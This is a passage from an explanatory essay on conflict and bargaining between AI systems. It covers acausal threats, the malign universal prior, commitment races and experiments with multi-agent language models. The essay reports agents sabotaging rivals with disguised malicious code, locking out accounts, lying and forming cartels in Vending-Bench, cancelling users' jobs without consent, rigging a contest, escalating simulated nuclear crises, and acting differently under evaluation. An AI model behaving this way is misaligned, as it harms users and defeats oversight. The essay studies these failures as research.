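Nobody has threatened the Oracle, and it has answered the question honestly. A farmer on a lost planet could object that no simulator would bother to create a poor farmer just to fool an Oracle. That is a good argument from the farmer's perspective, but the Oracle can reply that the farmer probably doesn't exist. So the Oracle and the people who rely on it can both reason well and still disagree about whether the world is real.

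Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for probabilities without asking how much each case matters. A real decision about the border affects large parts of a universe, whereas a simulated one affects only what the simulators choose to run. If the real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one, the one real Oracle should count for about a thousand times as much as the other 999 put together, so people who weigh their decisions this way will fight. This defence is weaker against simulators who reward or punish in their own world, as in the offer of ten real planets, though Matolcsi doesn't expect such cases to make much difference.

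### Manipulation through the universal prior

Matolcsi's story simplifies an argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2016 about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average over every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. These starting weights are called the "universal prior", and they favour simple explanations.

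Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains that such beings may want to influence anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior to make predictions. Suppose an AI is predicting what its camera will record. One program has to describe our laws of physics and then pick out the camera. Another describes a simple universe whose inhabitants deliberately reproduce the camera's data, copying it faithfully until an important decision and then changing it. Until then, both programs fit the data equally well, so the shorter one gets more weight. If the second program is 10 bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times as much weight as the first.

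Adding a whole civilisation could make a program shorter because the program doesn't have to describe the civilisation, which evolves from simple laws. The manipulators would also target only important decision-makers, which saves some bits, as Cole Wyeth points out in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The honest program has to specify that the data come from a sensor on a robot, and not from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Much of that information follows from the manipulators' interest in decision-makers, so their program doesn't have to specify it.

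Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it would take unlimited computing power. But Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argues in a review of Xu's essay that even without Solomonoff induction, any powerful AI is exposed to the problem if it prefers simple explanations, can estimate what other civilisations exist, and treats its own observations as the thing to explain. Kosoy calls this last habit "cartesian".

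In Kosoy's illustration, wizards summon a godlike being to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws but keeps wondering why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. The laws don't explain this, but a simulation built around the being would. The being concludes that simulators are its true summoners and sets out to serve them. Kosoy thinks a reliable defence would have to remove the AI's cartesian habit, so that its theories describe a world that contains the AI as one part among many.

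A commenter found this implausible for a mind like a person's, since no argument about other universes would persuade him to stab his family. He suggested that an AI should stop and ask its supervisors whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that stops for every small conflict will never do anything. If it tolerates some conflict, the manipulative explanations can still outweigh the true one, because a cartesian AI considers them astronomically more likely.

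There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Given enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate, so manipulators who keep making false predictions lose their influence over its predictions. But another reviewer of Xu's essay points out that this guarantee fails when the predictions affect what happens, as an Oracle's do. The guarantee also leaves open how much data is enough, and the manipulators might need only one well-timed false prediction.

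Wyeth lists what the manipulators would need. Their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. They must care a great deal about other universes, have the computing power for huge numbers of simulations, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators. The AI must be able to work out what they want. Each time an important moment passes without interference, the AI has a little more reason to think that nobody is manipulating it. Wyeth came to take Christiano's argument more seriously but still guesses that the universal prior is probably harmless in practice. The essay *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that beings inside a program couldn't compute the universal prior either, so it is unclear how they would find out where it is used.

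Kosoy's version is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on this exact method. It still requires an AI that trusts its reasoning about other universes enough to act against everything it can see. Matolcsi admits that probably none of this matters in the near future, and that there are more ordinary reasons not to stake a war on an Oracle's prediction.

### Committing before thinking

An AI that expects threats has a reason to enter a commitment race, binding itself to refuse them before it learns what they are. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their situation arose. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect.

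Among such agents, committing first is a large advantage. An agent is first if it commits before it learns of the other's commitment, and when it does so matters little. A civilisation a billion years older than ours would still be second if it worked out our commitments before making its own.

Thinking about the other agent is dangerous because an agent may discover that the other has made a commitment it will want to submit to. But an agent that commits early knows little when it commits. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about this for a short while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. Because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, they can't stop themselves from going to war when they meet many years later.

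He mentions two standards of fairness they might have chosen. Suppose the two AIs, A and B, have 100 units of something to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, in this case two-thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If each AI has committed itself to punishing anyone who offers it less than it would get under the standard that favours it, they need about 117 units to avoid punishment.

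Kokotajlo argues that even a clever AI would commit sooner than is best for everyone, because the advantage of committing early competes with its wish to think for longer. He responds to the objection that brutal threats are rare among people by arguing that AIs, unlike people, can bind themselves by changing their code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily couldn't commit to it. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet anyone else who would exploit a show of weakness.

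In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an AI could avoid simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw, but still hoped the method could keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from ending in disaster.

Kokotajlo worried about commitment races because of the stakes, though he was not certain they are a big problem and didn't claim that disaster is the default. An AI with human values that got into fights with agents across many universes could be worse than an AI that only wanted paperclips, because its enemies could hurt it by hurting people.

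### What updatelessness solves

An updateless agent has some protection from threats. If its original plan was to refuse, it won't yield when it learns of a threat, and a threatener that can predict this has no reason to threaten it.

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin test this idea on a game of Chicken in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. It drives on if it predicts that she will then swerve, and otherwise it swerves. Alice loses 10 points in a crash and 1 point if she swerves while the opponent drives on. If she waits to see what the opponent does, it drives on and she swerves. If she is updateless, she plans to drive on whatever happens, so the opponent swerves and she loses nothing.

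Suppose that, with probability p, the opponent is crazy and drives on no matter what Alice plans. Alice loses 10p on average if she plans to drive on, and 1 if she plans to swerve. So she should plan to swerve if p is greater than 0.1. An updateless Alice gets this right if she considered crazy opponents before she made her plan.

The difficulty comes when the driver didn't foresee that some drivers are crazy. She realizes this only when she sees the other car coming, which she had thought impossible, and her plan still tells her to drive on. More generally, Alignment Forum's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* explains that updateless decision theory works well in situations that the agent considered likely from the start, but in some senses it doesn't learn. An AI that became updateless early, to get ahead in a commitment race, would base every later decision on its limited early understanding.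 For instance, it might never have considered that others have a different idea of fairness.

Macé and colleagues propose that an agent should stay updateless but keep an open mind. When it thinks of a new possibility, it asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the beginning, and then follows the plan that would have been best with that probability. This differs from ordinary learning from evidence. If Alice decides she should have put the chance of a crazy driver at 20%, she doesn't raise it just because a car is coming at her. She swerves because driving on has an average loss of 2, while swerving has a certain loss of 1.

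But a sane opponent can predict this too, and drive at Alice so that she will think of crazy drivers and swerve. Similarly, a distant threatener could exploit an open-minded AI if reasoning about the threatener were enough to make the AI think of new possibilities. Macé and colleagues also describe a more guarded agent that refuses to change its plan whenever doing so would let someone exploit it. That agent loses nothing to the sane opponent, but it crashes into the crazy one. They show that in general no agent can both follow the plan that is best according to its improved beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the agent that others can sometimes exploit.

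That seems right for an early AI, whose first beliefs are likely to be poor. But then updatelessness doesn't end commitment races, because the AI still has to decide how long to think before it fixes its plan, and thinking for longer may expose it to another agent's commitment. Finnveden's list of projects for Forethought describes updateless decision theory as a few steps towards a solution that is still far off.

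### How far do the objections reach?

An AI might have to consider countless possible threateners. For every agent that would punish it for not building monuments, there may be another that would punish it for building them. If the two are equally likely and equally harsh, the AI can ignore both. This argument is strong while the AI has no idea which agents exist, but it weakens as the AI learns how common different values are. The AI might then find that one demand outweighs its opposite, as the Oracle did. Rival threateners may also share some demands. Matolcsi suggests that all possible simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and serves them.

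Making a threat also takes resources. Suppose the threatener loses 4 points by modelling the target, whether or not the target yields. With the earlier payoffs, the threat is worthwhile only if the chance of yielding is more than 5 in 11, or about 45%. If modelling loses the threatener 10 points, no threat is worthwhile. The actual loss depends on how detailed the model needs to be. The essay *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that an AI could save resources by punishing people in only a few randomly chosen universes. But that also makes the punishment less likely, and so less frightening.

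Threateners that follow causal decision theory (CDT) won't punish afterwards because they would gain nothing by it, but this doesn't stop updateless threateners. Together, these objections show that acausal threats between advanced AIs are unlikely to succeed easily, but none shows that they are impossible. Almost all of the difficulty comes from how little the two sides know about each other, and more capable AIs would know more.

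### Should early AIs think about this at all?

If a threat works only on a target that thinks about the threatener, an AI can protect itself by not thinking about the threatener. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky angrily told Roko in 2010 not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He wanted to leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a later AI that people could trust. The commenter who argued with Kosoy under Xu's essay would similarly try to keep an AI from rethinking the nature of reality without close supervision, perhaps by making it averse to doing so.

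Deliberate ignorance works only if a threatener can predict that the AI won't look, because the threatener then has nothing to gain from a threat. It is also much easier to undo than a vow to punish bullies, so an AI that avoids the subject for now can take it up later, with better theories and with people's agreement.

The rule would be hard to enforce. An AI that helps with cosmology or game theory will come close to the forbidden questions, and it has to recognise them to avoid them. Kosoy thought that training an AI to avoid them might be possible but not trivial. An AI kept ignorant would also forgo any gains from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), at least for a time. That loss seems small, since distant agents won't disappear while people study the matter, but the time for study may be short. Finnveden warns in his list for Forethought that if AIs begin to improve very quickly,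 knowledge about distant civilisations could grow quickly too. He suggests working out beforehand which information is safe to learn early and which calls for precautions.

There is a good case for spending most effort on ordinary conflict rather than acausal threats. Extortion and war between parties that can reach each other have happened throughout history, and researchers can already study how AIs behave in such situations. An acausal threat requires a distant agent to exist, know its target, and carry out punishments that nobody will see. Kokotajlo gives more weight to the stakes, and would not be surprised if solving bargaining mattered more than giving AIs the right values.

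Many of the same precautions help protect an AI against threats from both distant agents and agents it interacts with. An AI would be safer with both if it were slow to make irrevocable commitments and firm against extortion, or if it had a surrogate goal, which draws threats away from what it really values. The main precaution that only distant threats require is to keep early AIs away from the subject, and that would have little downside even if such threats are impossible.

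## How do current AI systems behave towards other AIs?

Researchers can study how today's language models treat each other by giving them a shared task or a game, though they can't yet observe superhuman AIs bargaining. Hammond and colleagues sort the possible failures into three kinds: miscoordination, between agents that want the same thing; conflict, between agents whose interests partly clash; and collusion, in which agents cooperate at other people's expense, as when sellers' agents fix prices.

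### Teams with a common goal

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both, so the models had to choose between saving lives and meeting the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445.

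A single agent put much more weight on saving lives than a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. More capable models did not have larger gaps in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

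Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a tendency psychologists have seen in bystanders, who each leave an emergency to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, so they often didn't notice that it missed patients. When a coder did notice, the team was less likely to try to fix the problem. Across the five models, single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. Among runs that were alike in whether anyone tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference was only 4 points.

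That is a correlation. The AI that labelled the transcripts also knew each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Coders who reviewed each other's work did little better, even when told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

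These agents mostly stuck to their assigned jobs, which is usually what people want from an AI. They weren't hostile or selfish.

Agents can also fail because they think too much alike. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to service A or service B. A could complete six jobs and B two. All the agents saw the same record of a recent success at A, and none could see what the others chose. In all 24 runs of one version with Claude Haiku, every agent chose A, so three jobs failed and B went unused. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 75%, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

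Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar rush. Agents that shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

Groups of agents also make poor use of what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that should have led the group to the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose it.

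AI systems can also fail to coordinate because they are too different. In a case study, Hammond and colleagues trained language models, now several generations old, on different driving conventions and then had them make way for an emergency vehicle. The models usually failed to coordinate, but rarely failed without this training.

### One agent per user

In the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, the agents that shared an overnight budget of AI usage each had their own user and no common goal. The researchers also tested three other settings, in which patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and programmers' agents competed for the machines that test code before a release. In all four settings, teams whose members could message each other did worse overall than a single coordinator serving everyone. The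 reasons varied, and few involved bargaining.

With the shared budget, the main problem was passivity. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models and the Chinese model Qwen also overstepped, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did.

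The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference. An agent that cancels a stranger's unimportant job to make room for an important one raises the group's total, but the stranger never agreed to it. A test that counts only that total would therefore reward behaviour that most users would resent.

At the clinic, an agent had to move somebody's routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. In 80% of the failures, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was seldom the cause. The agents were reluctant to displace anyone, so they gave most of the urgent patients in these failures an appointment on a later day. Over the runs that allow a comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when the agents could not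 message each other and 70% when they could.

Three instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success to 95%: insist on a same-day visit, act on information from another caller, and book before ending the call. A coordinator without these instructions reached 84%. Simple instructions worked because the agents could already do the job.

The personal assistants often acted too soon. One user in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In nearly every run, someone sent this request to the agent that would place the order, but that agent had seen the message before ordering in only 47 to 67% of runs. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73% succeeded when the agent had to read its messages before ordering, compared with 46% when they were run again without this change.

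Each of these failures looks fixable. With the shared budget, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when an extra agent directed the others and ranked jobs by value. But every remedy required somebody who could instruct all the agents or redesign their platform, and agents that work for rival companies or governments may have nobody with that power over them.

### Turf wars and vending machines

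Anthropic also set up a more direct conflict, based on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' software, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

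Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. But the Mythos models often locked out their rivals first and agreed to a truce afterwards, so a high rate of truces doesn't mean they avoided fighting.

The agents fought because they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, not because of the bluffing or shifts in power that Fearon uses to explain war. Many of the truces began when an agent realised the mistake, apologised, removed its malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

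In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust privately looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the project. A contest is much better than endless sabotage, but two of the three agents conceded what their users had asked for. How well they served those users depends on whether the users would have accepted the contest.

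Commercial competition can bring out worse behaviour. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, where AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. It left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

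Developers have good reason to train AIs to resist being cheated, although the Vending-Bench result suggests that this training can also teach them to cheat. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

Language models can be quite accommodating in calmer negotiations. In the trading games in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, they made cautious offers with many concessions, which other players rarely rejected. Aggressive statistical agents earned the most in these games.

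### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that AI models made no concessions in a simulated nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival superpowers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

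| Share of games in which the model reached at least this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these replacements, though it had already chosen a nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

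Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance.

This is worrying because a peaceful settlement usually requires somebody to accept less than they wanted. But the game itself may explain part of the result. Every game ended with a winner, and a model playing the leader of a superpower may just be trying to win, whereas a real leader would also have to live in the country afterwards.

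GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. It lost all its games without a deadline, because it was restrained and its opponents learned to exploit this. It won 75% of its games with a deadline, and its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. In two of these games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats or restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from the story's.

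Claude was also hard to predict from its past behaviour. At low levels of escalation it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than announced. These cases support DiGiovanni's argument that low-stakes dealings may be a poor guide to what an AI will do when the stakes are high.

Earlier models also tended to escalate conflicts. In a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe in a case study, all the models showed some tendency to escalate conflicts between imaginary nations. Payne cites another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

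In another of Hammond and colleagues' case studies, agents could give up resources so that another agent gained twice as much, and each new generation could learn from the most successful agents of the last. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while groups running GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't. All three models are now old, but the case shows that small differences in disposition can grow when agents copy whoever does best.

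### Do models cooperate with their own kind?

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) has more reason to cooperate the more its opponent resembles it. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models behave this way. Nine models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading a figure, between 0% and 100%, for their similarity to the other player. The researchers sampled each decision ten times.

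When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all the models except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated seven times out of ten at 80% similarity but never at 100%, a pattern that no standard theory supports.

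Kundu and colleagues also offer a simple model of this reasoning, in which similarity is the probability that the other player will change its plan in the same way you do. Under this model, giving is again the better choice in the copying example when that probability is more than one third. When they changed the payoffs in their own games, most of the AI models changed their behaviour roughly as this kind of calculation predicts.

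The models' written reasoning was mainly that cooperation was best for themselves, and it rarely mentioned the good of both players. This suggests that they weren't cooperating out of kindness. An AI that reasons like this could cooperate with its copies while staying loyal to its principal.

But the cooperation was easy to manipulate. Some models cooperated less when the instructions described how different the players were instead of how similar. Some cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. A selfish opponent might exploit such a model just by claiming to resemble it. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

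### Which decision theory do models prefer?

DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Caspar Oesterheld, about situations like Newcomb's problem, where an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have correct answers, and the other 130 ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Separating the two is useful because a model can understand causal decision theory and still reject it.

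Oesterheld and colleagues reported in December 2024 that models that scored higher on the first kind of question, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic again found, when testing Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably.

The forum post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* tested the main models of early 2026 on several puzzles. The models took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the "smoking lesion" problem, which resembles the example of the gene that makes people chew gum. Functional decision theory (FDT) gives both answers, while CDT and a simple version of EDT each give only one. But these puzzles are famous, so the models may have repeated arguments from their training data and might not act on them in unfamiliar situations.

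Training can also push models towards CDT. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, to train the model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory, although it had not been trained on that question. A plausible explanation is that defecting earns more than cooperating whatever move the copy makes, so training rewards defection. If so, developers could unintentionally make an AI less willing to cooperate with its copies, and the link found so far between capability and EDT might not continue.

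### Models that read each other's programs

Language models can write the kind of programs that theorists of program equilibrium study. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that could read their opponents' code, and let the models revise these programs over repeated games. Being able to read each other's code made cooperation possible, but only some of the programs cooperated, while others simply maximised their own payoff or were deceptive.

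*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret each other's policies approximately, because formal proofs are impractical for large neural networks. This could work with a much wider range of agents. But a model can misread a policy, and an opponent could write one that looks more cooperative than it is.

### Testing for rash commitments

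None of these experiments directly tests the Center on Long-Term Risk's biggest worry, that AIs will lock in incompatible demands. In April 2026, the Center published plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering better alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. It also wants to know whether models understand safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

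A model could fail these tests by misunderstanding what an SPI is, or by rejecting one because it is confused about the other side's incentives. It could also fail by being certain about a question that experts still dispute, or by making a high-stakes commitment without looking into the alternatives when it had plenty of time to do so. The Center focuses on such clear mistakes because a broader effort to discourage commitments could also prevent useful ones.

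The work is at an early stage. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, but this is an impression from using the models, not a measured result. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a first report on the tests as brief and says that very limited staff capacity is holding back progress. The guide *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* is mainly about how to do the testing and offers only a rough idea of what should count as a clear failure.

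The Center thinks that clear failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations. These failures could still matter a great deal if the commitments were irreversible. But if they are that rare, a few dozen successful conversations would be weak evidence that a system avoids them.

### From these tests to far stronger AIs

The results depend heavily on the instructions and the setting. Given three instructions, Opus 5's teams at the clinic went from doing worse than a coordinator to doing better, and GPT-5.2 was passive in some crises and ruthless in others. This is encouraging because developers can change how agents behave without making them more intelligent. But another user's instructions could undo the improvement, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of how agents will behave in another.

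The samples are also narrow. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, as did Anthropic, and Payne's conclusions rest on 21 games between models that newer ones have since replaced. Larger experiments take a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents would take about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

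Nothing real is at stake in most of these tests, and models may realise this. A model may be more aggressive in what it thinks is a war game than it would be in a real crisis, and better behaved than usual when it recognises a safety test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for sabotage and also measure whether they can tell evaluations from real use. This is less of a concern for the turf war than for the nuclear crises, because Anthropic modelled the turf war on behaviour that had already occurred outside a test.

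The largest difference between these agents and the AIs in Clifton's and DiGiovanni's arguments is that these agents could break their promises. In the nuclear crises, a leader could announce one thing and do another. In the turf war, any agent that still had access could have broken the truce. The AIs in Clifton's and DiGiovanni's arguments might be able to prove what they will do, and then be unable to change course. That could make peace easier to keep, or it could turn a misunderstanding like the one in the turf war into a permanent conflict.

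Experimenters could come closer by letting agents hand a negotiation over to other agents whose instructions nobody can change afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans tests of this kind of delegation, but it is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones. Far stronger AIs may see more clearly than today's models both the danger of a hasty commitment and what they could gain by committing first.

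## Would smarter or better-aligned AIs cooperate without special work?

Conflict destroys things that both sides want, so a very capable AI has good reason to avoid it and should be better at doing so than people are. Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, coined "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) If the hypothesis is true, researchers who study bargaining between AIs are working on a problem that will go away as AIs become more capable.

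Advanced AIs might have abilities that the states in Fearon's account of war lacked, such as letting each other inspect copies of themselves. They could also make a treaty binding by building a joint successor to carry it out, which researchers call a value handshake. An AI that can't yet do these things would have a reason to learn how. Vanessa Kosoy argues that uncooperative AIs have an incentive to rebuild themselves as cooperative ones if they see even a small chance that their peers will do the same.

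Another argument comes from history. A commenter on an online essay about worlds with many AIs argues that societies keep getting better at making and enforcing deals, and that violence has tended to decline even though weapons have grown more destructive. The commenter would happily bet that conflict will become less intense in the long run, and thinks the open question is how much effort to put into reducing it in the meantime. The essayist replies that arms races can happen even when everyone knows how much damage a war would do. The essayist adds that technology also helps people hide things, since missiles in the 1970s were easier to monitor than cyberweapons are today, and that intentions are easy to keep secret. The commenter accepts the point about arms races but expects automated inspections to help peace more than new ways of hiding things will harm it.

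Alignment seems to leave even less for researchers on AI cooperation to do. An AI that wants what its principal wants should ask its principal before starting a war. Such AIs could also do the research on bargaining, probably much faster than people can.

### When could the work make a difference?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), set out what would have to be true for work on conflict to add anything to work on alignment and capability. They are concerned with conflict that none of the AIs' principals would endorse after careful reflection. If two governments want a war and their AIs fight it, the problem lies with the governments. The conditions are:

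(conflict costs some AIs nothing, *or* capable AIs can't always avoid it)

*and*

(alignment isn't enough to prevent it, *or* people can reduce it even without alignment).

The work is pointless if both statements in either pair of brackets are false. For example, if aligned AIs never fought and nobody could influence misaligned ones, researchers should work on alignment instead. Even if at least one statement in each pair is true, an hour of work on alignment might still prevent more conflict than an hour of work on bargaining.

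An AI loses nothing from conflict only if there is no deal it would prefer, as with the purely spiteful and unforgiving AIs that Clifton considers unlikely. So the super-cooperative hypothesis mostly depends on whether capable AIs can always avoid conflicts they would rather not have.

### Able to fight before able to commit

AIs may become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves, examine an opponent's workings or foresee where their own reasoning will lead. Clifton warns that in that case, early AIs may not be much better than people at dealing with bluffs and broken promises. Models so far fit this pattern. The best can carry out long attacks on simulated company networks, but none can prove to another AI what it will do.

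Competition could also stop an AI from using an ability it has. Suppose an AI could make itself transparent to its rivals by spending three months on a new design, but would lose its lead because its closest rival is two months behind. Kosoy's argument therefore depends on how much the AI gives up by making the change. If there is a 5% chance that the rival will do the same, and cooperation between them is worth 100 points, rebuilding is worth 5 points on average. That is plenty if the change takes an afternoon, but far too little if a rival could conquer the AI in the meantime.

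Partial progress might even make things worse. An AI that becomes somewhat better at making credible commitments may also make more threats, and it will have to carry out the ones that fail. So even if perfect commitment would bring peace, the period before AIs achieve it might be more dangerous.

Some limits on cooperation may never go away. Clifton imagines vast civilisations of AIs in the far future whose willingness to fight depends on too many things for a short summary to capture. A neighbour might have to run simulations that take a lot of computation to find out whether such a civilisation would fight over a star. Even AIs that can prove anything and keep every promise can still lock in incompatible demands.

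### How could an AI check that the code is real?

A reader of Clifton's argument asked how an AI that receives a copy of another AI could tell that the copy is genuine. One author replied that, as far as they knew, research on programs that read each other's code doesn't really address this. Advanced AIs might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee, but they might also find new ways to deceive each other, and the author was unsure which ability would prove stronger.

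Suppose A wants to inspect B. B could open up the computers it is running on, so that A reads the code in use and not a copy that B has prepared. But this might be a weakened version of B, with a stronger one running elsewhere. To rule that out, A would have to keep track of every copy of B, including any that are offline and waiting for a signal. Giving A this access also puts B at A's mercy, unless B has copies elsewhere, and A is worried about those copies.

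A digital signature could prove that a file came from B, but not that the file describes B. The evidence would be more convincing if both AIs ran on servers that a neutral party controlled and had watched from the beginning. That might work for two companies in the same country, but two rival states would have to find a party they both trusted with what may be their most powerful weapon.

Even if A has the right code, it still has to understand it. Today's AIs are huge networks of numbers with no goal written down anywhere in them, and reading those numbers may reveal as little about an AI's goals as a brain scan would about a stranger's honesty. A could run the copy and watch what it does, but a copy that realises it is being tested can behave well until the test ends.

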